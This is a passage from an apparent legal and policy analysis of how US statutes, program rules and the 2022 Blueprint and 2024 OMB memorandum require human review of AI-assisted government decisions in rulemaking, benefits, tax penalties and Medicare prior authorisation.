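ACUS concluded in Recommendation 2011-1 that the APA does not require a person to read every copy of identical or nearly identical comments, and that agencies may use reliable software to organise them. Recommendation 2021-1 encourages agencies to use tools that find duplicates. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services has listed such a tool in its AI use case inventory.

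Grouping near-duplicate letters can hide new points. If 39,000 people send the same letter and one of them, a respiratory nurse, adds a paragraph about ventilators failing in the cold, the software may group the nurse's letter with the rest. An official who reads only the summary will not know that the nurse has raised a new point to answer. Staff can reduce this risk by having the software highlight every departure from the standard letter and reading those passages themselves.

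### Drafting rules with AI

In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that DOGE had built an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to help eliminate about half of some 200,000 federal regulations. At the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the tool had helped make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of regulations in under two weeks. A department employee told the Post that the tool had misread the law in several places. Wired had reported in April that the department's staff had to justify any disagreement with the AI's recommendations. This reverses the burden that the APA imposes, since under *State Farm* an agency must give good reasons for repealing a rule.

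The Department of Transportation went further, according to a January 2026 ProPublica report. The department, which writes safety rules for aircraft, pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals, planned to draft new regulations with Google's Gemini and have them ready for White House review within 30 days. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing, although the sample it produced lacked some of the actual regulatory text. "We want good enough," said the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, who told staff that the department did not need perfect rules or even very good ones.

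Nothing in the APA forbids an official from adopting text that a model wrote, and officials already adopt text from junior lawyers. But under *Chenery* the agency has to defend the rule on the explanation in its published preamble. Somebody therefore has to check that the cited studies exist and support the rule, that the statute allows it, and that the agency's responses address the substance of significant comments. An official with authority must also decide to adopt the rule. Since courts presume that officials did this work, a challenger's best evidence will usually be a mistake in the published text.

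Officials must also compare the final rule with the proposal. Courts require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposed one, so that the public has fair notice. A memo from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2024) traces the phrase to a 1974 case in which the court said that an agency "may and should draw on the comments". A model that redrafts a long rule after the comment period could change an obligation without being asked, and the agency might then need a second round of comments.

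ACUS Recommendation 2023-3 covers the use of AI to review existing rules. It advises agencies to disclose any algorithmic tool whose analysis influences a new rulemaking and to explain how the tool contributed. The APA does not expressly require this, so an agency that ignores the advice may leave commenters unaware that it used a model to pick the rule for repeal.

An agency can skip advance comment if it has good cause, meaning that notice would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to rely on this exception, where consistent with law, to repeal regulations they considered unlawful. ACUS's *Procedures for Noncontroversial and Expedited Rulemaking* explains that agencies also use it for interim-final rules, which normally take effect at once. ACUS has long urged agencies that use such rules to invite comments afterwards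 and respond to them. If an agency can draft a repeal in twenty minutes, its argument that it had no time for advance comment is, if anything, weaker.

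## Statutes and program rules that require a specific human act

Neither the APA nor due process clearly entitles Ruth Keller to have a person look at her file. Congress can grant that right for a particular program by statute, and an agency can do so by regulation. Statutes and regulations require some human act in data matching, tax penalties, food aid and medical coverage. These acts range from investigating a fact to approving a form, and the exceptions often determine how much protection a requirement provides.

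### Checking a data match

Suppose Ruth eventually wins her allowance. A year later, her agency runs a computer match of its recipients against another agency's wage records and finds $1,900 paid in March under her Social Security number. The 1988 amendments to the Privacy Act bar the agency from cutting off her payments on that basis alone. *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees, § 552a* requires it first to verify the information independently, send Ruth its findings and tell her that she can contest them. It must then wait until the program's response period ends, or 30 days if the program has none.

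Under Congress's definition of verification, the agency must investigate and confirm the specific information it plans to act on, including, where relevant, the amount of the income, whether Ruth actually had the use of it, and when. The $1,900 might be late pay for work she did before her injury, or the wages of a stranger whose employer mistyped a number. Michigan's unemployment agency got the timing wrong when it averaged quarterly wages, though the Privacy Act would not have applied there if the state compared only its own records.

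The statute does not require a human to do the checking. For some facts, a second, separate database might be enough confirmation. But a wage file can't show whether Ruth ever had the use of the money, so somebody will usually have to ask her or the employer. The agency can skip verification if its Data Integrity Board, a panel of senior officials who oversee matching, decides that the information covers only a person's identity and the benefits another agency paid them, and is very likely accurate. Ruth still gets notice and time to respond, unless waiting could endanger public health or safety.

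These provisions apply to "any computerized comparison" of the kinds the statute covers, so an agency cannot avoid them by replacing an old matching program with AI. But they have large gaps. They protect only citizens and permanent residents, so they did not cover the foreign students whose records ICE terminated in 2025. They would not cover Ruth's original denial either, because software that scores her medical file alone does not compare two sets of records. Congress also excluded matches for tax administration and matches that the Department of Health and Human Services runs to look for fraud, waste and abuse.

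Before agencies exchange records for matching, they must sign an agreement that estimates the savings and reports any assessments of the records' accuracy. The agreement lasts at most 18 months, can be renewed for one year, and is available to anyone who asks for a copy. An agency may not supply records if it has reason to believe that the recipient is skipping verification, so much of the enforcement depends on one agency being willing to stop supplying records to another.

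### A supervisor's approval for tax penalties

Congress required less for penalties at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Under *§6751. Procedural requirements*, the IRS may not assess a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the person who first decided on it, or a designated higher official, has "personally approved (in writing)" that decision. A 2023 Federal Register notice traces this requirement to a 1998 Senate report, which expressed concern that examiners were imposing penalties without approval and using them as bargaining chips.

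The requirement has two exceptions. One covers a list of particular penalties, including those for filing late and underpaying estimated tax. The other covers any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), a married couple had claimed a frivolous deduction. IRS software processed their case, calculated a penalty for substantially understating their tax and produced the notice, without an examiner taking part. The Tax Court held that the second exception applied, so nobody had to approve the penalty. The statute's wording supports that result, because it requires approval by an immediate supervisor and software does not have one.

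The IRS wrote the exception into regulations, *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), which took effect on December 23, 2024. A penalty counts as automatic if an IRS program generates the notice proposing it. It stops being automatic if the taxpayer challenges the penalty or the underlying tax and an IRS employee considers the response. For example, a taxpayer might leave some freelance income off a return and owe another $9,000 in tax, plus a 20 percent penalty of $1,800. If the taxpayer doesn't respond to the notice, the penalty can go through without human approval. If the taxpayer disputes the penalty and an employee decides that it should stand, a supervisor must also approve it.

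This makes some sense for arithmetic, because a supervisor adds little to a calculation that depends only on the size of the shortfall. It makes less sense as a safeguard against software, because Congress exempted the very cases that involve no human. Read literally, the regulation could also cover a penalty that requires judgment, such as one for negligence, if an AI model proposed it and the system sent the notice. The American Bar Association's tax section had wanted the IRS to expressly adopt the *Walquist* factors, according to Tax Notes' *ABA Tax Section Suggests Changes to Proposed Supervisory Approval Regs*.

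When a supervisor does have to act, the requirement is easy to meet, since any writing that shows assent is enough, including an email. The tax section had asked for digital signatures with timestamps, but the IRS replied that requiring them would go beyond the statute, as EY (2025) reported. In *Belair Woods v. Commissioner* (2020), the Tax Court held that a manager's signature on the approval form was sufficient. A supervisor who approves forty penalties in one morning has therefore probably complied.

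Most of the litigation has concerned when the supervisor must approve the penalty. In *Chai v. Commissioner* (2017), the Second Circuit refused to uphold a penalty because the IRS had not shown that a supervisor approved it by the time it issued the notice of deficiency, the formal letter that lets a taxpayer go to the Tax Court before paying. The Tax Court later required earlier approval, generally before the IRS sent the letter offering an internal appeal. Other appeals courts were more lenient. In *Kroner v. Commissioner* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit accepted approval at any time before the IRS assessed the penalty.

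The 2024 regulations generally give supervisors until the notice of deficiency is mailed to approve a penalty, according to Mondaq's *Final regulations issued on penalty supervisory approval*. For penalties that the Tax Court cannot review beforehand, the supervisor has until assessment. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Treasury Finalizes Controversial Regulations on IRS Penalty Oversight but Debate Continues*, objected that this requires only last-minute sign-off. The objection is strong if Congress wanted to stop examiners from using penalties to bargain, because an examiner can threaten an unapproved penalty throughout an audit. The IRS can answer that the statute mentions assessment but not negotiation. Since *Loper Bright*, judges owe the agency no deference on which reading is better.

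### Public employees for food aid

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps, helps roughly 36 million people buy groceries. States run it under federal rules, and the US Department of Agriculture's Food and Nutrition Service oversees it. The agency's *Toolkit for States’ Use of Nonmerit Personnel* explains that the SNAP statute and regulations require states to use merit staff, meaning public employees hired under a merit system, for certification. These employees must interview applicants, determine eligibility and benefit levels, and make case changes that may affect either. The agency says it has seen "systemic failures" when states gave such work to private contractors and other outsiders.

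Congress wrote this rule with contractors in mind, but it also limits software. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (January 2024) explains how, and distinguishes bots that follow fixed rules from AI and other tools that flag cases for extra review. States only have to notify the agency of the listed kinds of bot, but they need its approval before using AI. A state's request must explain how it will limit bias, what the tool will change for merit staff, how it will monitor accuracy and how it will audit individual actions if someone appeals.

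The memo's examples give a fair idea of where the agency drew the line:

| State | What the bot does | What is left for merit staff |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Fills in some renewal applications and flags mismatches | Reviewing the case and renewing it |
| Illinois | Processes periodic reports that show no changes | Incomplete reports and any with changes |
| New Mexico | Registers applications from people already in the system | Registering everyone else |
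| Texas | Sends a notice of adverse action to one-person households that official records list as dead | No step before the notice goes out, on the memo's description |

Texas requires a perfect match with death records, which should make mistakes rare. If a mistake occurs, the recipient may be the first to notice it, on reading the letter.

The memo relied partly on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service reissued the memo that February as *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025). The new version removed the reference to the order and dropped equity as a consideration behind the policy, but kept the approval requirement, the questions about bias and the examples. Notices on the revised pages state that guidance lacks the force of law unless a statute or contract provides it. If a state ignored the memo,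 the agency would have to rely on the SNAP statute and regulations.

The staffing rule is now less secure. In March 2025 the Office of Personnel Management advised that states could choose their own staffing methods where no other statute or regulation requires a particular one. The SNAP statute does require one, but USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), a May 14 memo, says the agency is reviewing how that requirement fits with the OPM advice. In the meantime, the agency invites states to propose demonstration projects in which other staff certify cases. The memo does not mention AI. But if a state won approval to let a contractor certify cases, the same company could supply both the software that flags a family and the worker who decides what to do about the flag.

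States also have a new financial reason to automate. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 will make most states with payment error rates of at least 6 percent pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of SNAP benefit costs, which the federal government used to cover in full. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports a national error rate of 10.62 percent in fiscal 2025. Nevada spent about $1 million on a tool that gives cases a risk score, and West Virginia bought the same technology.

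Michigan's AI tool for reviewing food aid cases, MiCARA, checked 17,500 cases in three months and found $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 per case checked. The state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case wrongly. A spokesperson said the eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reported that in August the state's ACLU asked whether Michigan had obtained federal approval. MiCARA appears to be the kind of tool that needs this approval.

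The main error rate counts overpayments and underpayments, but not eligible people whom a state turned away. A caseworker who ignores a correct flag can cost the state money, whereas rejecting an eligible family because of a false flag doesn't change that rate. The staffing rule ensures that a public employee makes the decision, but it doesn't protect the employee from the pressure to act on flags.

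Medicaid has a similar rule but leaves more room for automation. A state's Medicaid agency may delegate eligibility decisions only to a government agency with merit-based personnel standards. But federal rules require states to renew people's coverage from data they already hold whenever they can, and many states use software to do this. In 2023, federal officials found that systems in about 30 states were checking eligibility for whole households instead of each person, so children lost coverage because of a parent's circumstances or missing paperwork. Nearly half a million people, many of them children, were due to get their coverage back.

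### Clinicians and Medicare denials

Medicare is the federal health insurance program for people over 65 and some disabled people. About half of its members are covered by private insurance plans called Medicare Advantage. Before such a plan can refuse care as medically unnecessary, federal regulations require a physician or other suitable health professional with expertise in the relevant field of medicine to review the decision, but the plan can approve care without this review.

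The regulations also specify what the plan must consider, so a signature alone is not enough. A decision about medical necessity must take account of the patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained in February 2024 that plans may use algorithms to assist with these decisions. An algorithm that bases the decision on a larger data set instead of the individual's circumstances does not comply. If software predicts a 17-day nursing home stay from data on similar patients, the plan cannot end payment on day 17 without checking the patient's current condition.

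Patients have alleged that insurers do this. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let a lawsuit over UnitedHealth's use of such a prediction tool continue, but only on claims that the insurer had broken its contract with patients and its duty of good faith. In April, CMS left the clinician requirement in place but declined to finalise a further proposal on AI that would have required Medicare Advantage plans to ensure equitable access to care however they made their decisions.

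Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required advance approval until January 2026. CMS then began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Technology companies review the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a human clinician must review every denial.

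CMS officials took questions in July 2025 but did not clarify how much clinical review they would expect, according to Reed Smith's *CMS launches WISeR model to target waste*. A clinician might satisfy the review requirement by reading a machine's summary instead of examining the scans.

This matters because of how the companies are paid. Medicare reimburses its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews, while WISeR companies receive a share of the spending they avert. CMS did include some safeguards. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, it bears the cost of repeated requests, and poor quality scores reduce its pay. These rules should discourage obviously bad denials that somebody challenges, but they do much less when a doctor simply stops making requests.

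Under CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, companies have 72 hours to answer a request made through their online portals. In February, early in the program, CMS wrote to Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were awaiting decision letters, some for as long as 23 days. CMS learned that Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no letters. It told Virtix Health, in Washington, that the company's pattern of denials raised questions about whether it was following the program's guidance. Genzeon accepted responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

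The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained these letters and about 1,000 pages of earlier records by suing CMS. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) describes them for the group as evidence of widespread delays and denials, with reports of harm to patients. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) reported that doctors and patients interviewed by KFF Health News called the trial "horrendous". Hanson notes more cautiously that the CMS letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks.

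Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) summarises the best evidence on the program's overall effect, a study of health records from the first six months. Patients in the six states received 15 percent fewer steroid injections than expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other targeted services. The gap narrowed after the first three months. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. They also could not separate denials by a clinician from delays, or from treatments that doctors never requested.

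The pilot also raises the earlier questions about rulemaking and delegation. CMS set it up through a notice, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), which it regarded as guidance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, disagreed in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (May 2026), concluding that the notice was a rule that CMS should have sent to Congress before it took effect. GAO also found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. Medicare's regular contractor issues the denial, but it follows the company's decision. CMS relies on a statute that lets it waive other Medicare requirements to test new ways of paying for care, so a challenge under *U.S. Telecom* would depend on whether that power covers requirements about who decides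 claims.

GAO's conclusion did not stop the program, because the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing whether an agency complied with the Act. But the conclusion gave Congress a faster way to cancel the notice. A House resolution, *H.J. Res. 187* (2026), followed a week later. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 along party lines against taking up its own version (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had backed a ban on funding the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*), but the bill containing it stalled. The stopgap law that funds the government expires on December 11, so opponents may try again in the next spending bill.

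### When nobody does the required act

| Decision | Required act | Judgment or sign-off? | What the person can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting benefits after a data match | Investigate and confirm the facts | Judgment about specific facts | Appeal within the program; sue a federal agency for damages in narrow cases |
| Tax penalty | Supervisor approves in writing | Sign-off | Have the penalty cancelled |
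| SNAP eligibility | Public employee decides | Judgment | Ask for a hearing on eligibility |
| Medicare Advantage denial | Qualified clinician reviews, and the plan considers the patient's own history | Judgment | Ask the plan to reconsider, then go to an independent reviewer |
| WISeR denial | Clinician reviews | Unclear | Submit the request again, or appeal once Medicare denies the claim |

Of the human acts required by the statutes and rules in this section, approving a tax penalty is the slightest, but taxpayers have the strongest remedy when it is missing. They do not owe the penalty, even if they plainly deserved it. This is why taxpayers have fought so hard over the dates and signatures on approvals, and it gives the IRS a good reason to keep proof of both.

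If a federal agency skipped verification and stopped Ruth's allowance, she could sue it under the Privacy Act, but she could recover damages only if the breach was intentional or wilful. Although the statute sets a minimum of $1,000, the Supreme Court held in *Doe v. Chao* (2004) that a person must first prove some actual damages, and in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) that distress alone does not count. If the agency restored her money after two months, she might have only a late fee and some interest to claim. She could not bring this kind of suit against a state agency.

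A SNAP applicant can ask for a hearing and argue that the state got her income wrong. It would be much harder for her to sue on the ground that software did a caseworker's job. The staffing rule is a condition that states accept in return for federal money, and in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025) the Supreme Court made it harder for individuals to enforce such conditions. Enforcement therefore falls mainly to the Agriculture Department, which is considering how much of the rule to keep.

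Medicare Advantage members who ask their plan to reconsider a denial can get a second physician's view, and if the plan still refuses, the case goes to an outside reviewer. WISeR patients are in a weaker position because, as GAO describes the process, they can appeal only after Medicare denies a claim, and there is normally no claim until they have had the treatment. A patient whose request fails must either have the doctor ask again or get the treatment, knowing that Medicare will deny the claim, and then appeal.

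## The 2022 Blueprint and the 2024 OMB memorandum

Congress has required human involvement one program at a time, so what Ruth Keller can expect depends on which program she applies to. In 2022 the White House published a general list of protections for anyone whose rights or benefits depend on an automated system, and in 2024 it ordered federal agencies to apply many of them. The list included access to a human being, but each stage of drafting added conditions to that access.

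### The Blueprint's fifth principle

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) sets out five principles. The first four concern safe and effective systems, discrimination, data privacy, and notice and explanation. The fifth, "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback", is about letting people deal with a human instead of the software, and about having someone on hand to put its mistakes right.

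The 2022 Blueprint says that people should be able to opt out of an automated system and use a human process instead, where appropriate. It also says that notice of this choice should be brief and clear, that the human process should be reasonably quick, and that nobody should be worse off for choosing it.

A person should also be available to reconsider a result when the system fails or someone contests what it did. If a system can withhold wages or impose an immediate financial penalty, that person should be available at once or, where possible, before the harm occurs. Staff must then enter the reviewer's decision in every part of the system and undo the consequences of the old one. In one of the office's examples, a hospital's software confused a woman's medication history with her dog's, and she was refused pain relief. She tracked down the mistake, but her doctors were afraid to override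 the system.

The office wanted anyone who runs an automated system or interprets its output to have regular training, including on how to avoid automation bias. It also wanted organisations to assess whether human involvement was producing good results.

The last part covers "sensitive domains", including criminal justice, employment, education and health. A system may give people information or a favourable result directly, but it should not intervene in a high-risk situation, such as a sentencing decision or medical care, until a human has considered the case. Ruth's agency could therefore let software approve claims and have people review the refusals, which was also the cheaper arrangement in the earlier example of 100,000 claims.

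The Blueprint was not binding. It disclaimed any legal force, and it stated that its principles did not limit any lawful activity of a government agency and that applying them might sometimes be inappropriate.

### From white paper to instruction

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, allowed parts of the Blueprint to become binding policy. The order, as quoted by Friedler and Selbst, instructed OMB to specify "required minimum risk-management practices" for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. These were to include, "where appropriate", several practices derived from the Blueprint and from a risk framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), such as giving notice that AI was in use and providing human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions. OMB added an opt-out and a human check before high-risk decisions, which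 were not on the order's list.

OMB published a draft two days after the order, received 208 written comments, and issued the final text, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on March 28, 2024.

Friedler and Selbst conclude that OMB drew heavily on the Blueprint in writing the memorandum. The wording of the two documents supports this, though Friedler co-wrote the Blueprint and might be inclined to see its influence. Both documents group the interests they protect under civil rights and privacy, equal opportunities, and access to critical services. Both call for "timely human consideration" through "a fallback and escalation system". The NIST framework, by contrast, leaves each organisation to decide which risks it will tolerate.

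The conditions changed more than the vocabulary did, as a comparison with the White House draft of November 2023 makes clear.

| | Blueprint | 2023 draft | 2024 memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Automated systems that could meaningfully affect rights, opportunities or access | AI whose output is "a basis" for a decision with significant effects | AI whose output is "a principal basis" for such a decision |
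| Human check before the system acts | Before any high-risk decision in a sensitive domain | Before AI intervenes directly in a high-risk decision | For whatever decisions the agency identifies |
| Notice of an adverse decision | An explanation of how and why the system contributed | Where practicable, if AI meaningfully influenced the outcome | If the use of AI resulted in the decision |
| Human reconsideration | Available to anyone who contests the result | Required | Required where practicable |
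| Opt-out | Where appropriate | Where practicable | Where practicable, with an exception for fraud detection |

Most of the changes gave agencies more discretion. OMB made the notice requirement stricter by removing "where practicable", but also narrowed it by requiring a closer link between the AI and the decision.

### Which software counts as AI

The Blueprint covered all automated systems, on the reasoning that simple tools can also do harm, while the OMB memorandum covered only AI. The memorandum took its definition of AI from the 2018 defence act and added guidance on how to read it. Under that guidance, no system is too simple to qualify, but the definition excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules".

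Suppose Ruth's program pays people who have worked in at least five of the last ten years and whose household income is below $2,100 a month. Officials wrote both conditions, but software applies them to every application and sends out the refusals without anyone seeing the file. The memorandum did not apply to this decision, even though it is fully automated and matters a great deal to the applicant.

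Suppose the agency also wants to detect fraud. An analyst fits a statistical model to 50,000 old claims, some of which turned out to be fraudulent. The model starts every claim at −2.5. It adds 1.9 if the applicant recently changed bank accounts, 1.3 if another claimant has the same address, and 0.9 if the applicant moved within the past year. Since her injury, Ruth has changed bank accounts and moved in with her sister, who receives the same allowance. Her total is 1.6. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−1.6), converts this to 0.83, or a fraud score of 83 out of 100.

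The model is a simple regression that anyone could work out on a pocket calculator, but it still counts as AI because its weights came from data. Friedler and Selbst stress that the definition includes such regressions, and note that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses them to assess patient risk in its health system.

If an investigator had instead picked the same four numbers from experience, Ruth would still have scored 83, but the memorandum would not have applied. This is odd, because nobody would have checked the investigator's numbers against real cases. The Colorado benefits system with more than 900 incorrect rules would have been outside the definition for the same reason, even if a federal agency had run it. The name search that led to the termination of foreign students' records would probably have been outside it too.

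Some commenters asked OMB to include automated decision systems expressly. In its replies, published in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB refused because such systems do not always use AI and because it wanted to keep the definition in the statute that had told it to write the guidance. The second reason is only partly convincing. The exclusion for human-written rules appears in OMB's own guidance, not in the statutory definition, and in the same replies OMB claimed a long-standing power to set policy for government information technology in general. Still, there was a practical reason for a limit, since without one an agency might have had to write an impact assessment for every spreadsheet that affected someone's benefits.

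The memorandum also applied only to the part of a system that relied on AI. If Ruth's agency ran the fraud score and the income formula in the same program, it had to test the score but not the formula.

### When AI is a principal basis for a decision

AI was "rights-impacting" if its output served as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity, and that decision or action had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on a protected interest, such as access to critical government services. OMB did not define "principal", but it wrote "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", which allowed a decision to have more than one.

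Whether Ruth's score of 83 is a principal basis for a decision therefore depends on how the agency uses it. If the system automatically freezes claims that score 80 or higher, the score is plainly a principal basis for the freeze. If an investigator then obtains payroll records, finds a job she did not disclose and denies the claim because of it, the score led to the investigation but was probably not a principal basis for the denial. If the investigator instead glances at the file, finds nothing and denies the claim as "high risk", the score is a principal basis even though a human signed the letter, since a person's approval of the output did not by itself exempt AI from the definition.

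OMB did not leave agencies to work this out from nothing. An appendix listed uses that it presumed to be rights-impacting if the AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. They included:

- deciding who is eligible for critical government services, or who loses them;
- detecting fraudulent use of government services and assigning penalties in benefit programs;
- allocating care in public health insurance;
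- choosing whom to audit;
- assessing the risk posed by immigrants and travellers;
- screening job applicants and managing employees.

Ruth's fraud score is on this list. Her agency's Chief AI Officer could still determine that it did not meet the definition, but only based on a documented risk assessment of that system. The officer could not delegate the determination, had to report it to OMB within 30 days, and generally had to publish a summary with the reasons.

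### Testing before use

Before using rights-impacting AI, an agency had to write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, expected benefit, risks and data quality. It also had to test the tool in conditions close to those of actual use. Someone not directly involved in developing the tool then had to review the results. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the AI.

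The agency also had to check whether the tool performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others, and consult the communities it would affect. For fraud tools, OMB accepted that an agency could not realistically consult the people it was investigating, and suggested consulting civil society groups or outside experts instead. Once the tool was in use, the agency had to monitor it and test it again at least once a year.

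These duties might have helped Ruth more than any right to talk to someone. The agency could have learned from a realistic test or a disability group that people often move in with relatives after a serious injury. It could then have corrected the model's weight for shared addresses before the model flagged her.

### Ruth's claim under the human provisions

Suppose the agency was using the score in January 2025, when the duties were in force, and had no extension or waiver. Ruth applied online and scored 83, and an investigator took up her file.

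Ruth should already have had some warning. The agency had to describe the tool in plain language in its AI use case inventory. It also had to give reasonable notice to people who dealt with a service that relied on AI and were likely to be affected by the AI, if possible before the AI took any action that significantly affected them. The agency could withhold sensitive law enforcement information, so Ruth might have learned that a fraud model existed but not that a new bank account counted against her.

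The investigator should have had periodic training on this particular tool, including how to interpret its output and guard against automation bias. Good training would have explained that a shared address raises the score and that relatives often claim from the same program. OMB let the agency decide how often to provide training. It also required "assessment" of the people who used the tool, but set no standard for them to meet.

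The agency also had to review its uses of AI and identify any decisions or actions that the AI could not take without additional human oversight. Ruth's agency might have concluded that the score could trigger an inquiry but that only an officer could freeze a claim. It might equally have allowed the automatic freeze. OMB did not name any decision that always needed a person, which is where the final text differs most from the Blueprint. Where immediate human intervention was not practicable, the agency needed a fail-safe to minimise the risk of significant harm. For a freeze, that could be a rule that it ends after ten days unless an officer confirms the suspicion.

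If the investigator decided that Ruth and her sister were running a scheme and denied the claim, the agency had to notify her. OMB listed the denial of benefits and "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as examples of decisions that required notice. The letter had to tell her how to contact the agency and, if she had a right of appeal, how to use it. Presumably it also had to mention the AI, since agencies already had to tell people about denials, but the text does not explicitly require this. An agency that wanted to avoid giving notice could also have argued that the denial resulted from the investigator's conclusions and not from the use of AI. That argument would have been harder under the draft, which required notice whenever AI had meaningfully influenced the outcome.

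An agency could explain a model's result by describing the data, the design of the tool and its place in the wider decision. OMB did not expect a perfect account of how the model reached that result, though other law might require more. OMB explained that the practices added to existing duties and did not replace them, in reply to commenters who feared that an agency could waive the notice that due process requires. Ruth's agency would still have had to give its grounds under section 555 of the APA.

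Ruth replies that the other claimant at her address is her sister, who has multiple sclerosis. Where practicable, the agency had to give Ruth timely human consideration and, if appropriate, a remedy. It could use an existing appeal process. Ruth's program already offers reconsideration by a different official, so this duty added little to her challenge to the denial. The duty could have added more while her claim was frozen, because many programs let people appeal a denial but not a delay. If an agency could not offer an appeal, it had to find another way for people to oversee the AI.

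She could not have opted out of the score. Agencies generally had to offer a convenient way to choose a human alternative, where practicable, but not if they used the AI solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud. This exception is sensible because people committing fraud have the strongest reason to opt out. An agency that also used the score to decide which honest-looking claims to process first could not rely on the exception. Even when the exception applied, the agency still had to meet the requirements for training, notice and human reconsideration.

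For other tools, such as one that scored Ruth's medical file, a Chief AI Officer could waive the opt-out by showing that the human alternative would be less fair or that offering it would cause the agency undue hardship.

If the agency had done none of this, Ruth could not have sued to enforce the memorandum, because neither it nor its successor created rights for the public. She would have had to return to arguments about reasons, records and due process.

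### Deadlines, extensions and waivers

Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to apply the minimum practices to rights-impacting AI or stop using it. The draft had set August 1, but OMB extended the deadline because many commenters thought that date unrealistic. The minimum practices did not apply to intelligence agencies, and the memorandum did not cover AI used as part of a national security system. Agencies also did not have to follow the practices when they were only evaluating a product they might buy, or testing a system in controlled conditions in order to comply.

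An agency that could not meet the deadline for a particular use could ask OMB for a nonrenewable extension of up to a year. It had to apply before October 15, justify the delay, describe its interim safeguards and submit a plan for full compliance.

An agency's own Chief AI Officer could waive one or more practices for a specific tool after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct the agency's critical work. For example, a fraud unit might have argued that telling applicants about the score would help criminals evade it. Waivers had no fixed end date, but the officer had to report each one to OMB within 30 days, certify every year that it was still valid, and publish a summary and justification where the law allowed.

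The threat to shut systems down was new, and one commenter doubted that OMB had the power to make it. OMB cited the two statutes that required it to write the guidance, as well as its older authority over information technology. Other commenters wanted OMB to withhold budget approval from agencies that did not comply. OMB answered that it had several ways to oversee agencies and would not commit to that one.

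The duties in the 2024 memorandum were in force for about four months before OMB replaced it on April 3, 2025. An agency with a full year's extension for a particular use of AI never had to comply with them for that use.

### Too many procedures for low-risk tools

Stanford RegLab (2023), a group that works with agencies on data science, supported the draft overall in a letter but thought its procedures would apply to far too many tools. It pointed out that the draft's definition could cover a campsite permit or the price of posting a parcel. RegLab's director, Daniel Ho, signed the letter along with a former justice of the California Supreme Court and several former federal officials.

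Their most extreme example was the Postal Service, which began adopting optical character recognition, the automatic reading of text and digits, in 1965. They argued that the mail would stop if every sender could demand that a person read the address instead. They made a similar point about benefits. An agency may use AI to digitise documents, search a medical file or spot errors in a draft decision, and a claimant can't sensibly opt out of a search tool used deep within the process. The group also saw no reason to give claimants who could already appeal a denial a separate appeal about the AI. Delay hurts claimants too. In 2023, the letter noted, Internal Revenue Service staff were still typing in figures from paper tax returns by hand, and 10.2 million returns were waiting.

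OMB addressed much of this by narrowing "a basis" to "a principal basis", letting agencies use their existing appeals, and adding the fraud exception and the waiver for undue hardship. Reading an address on an envelope would not have met the final definition anyway, because it has no legal or similarly significant effect on anyone.

The distinction between low-level tools and decision tools is less reliable than the letter implies. If a scanner reads Ruth's monthly income of $1,800 as $7,800, the income formula will produce a refusal, and the scanning error will in effect have determined the outcome of her claim. OMB recognised in its replies that a tool's use matters more than its type. It observed that a program that summarises news articles needs very different testing from one that summarises applications for veterans' benefits.

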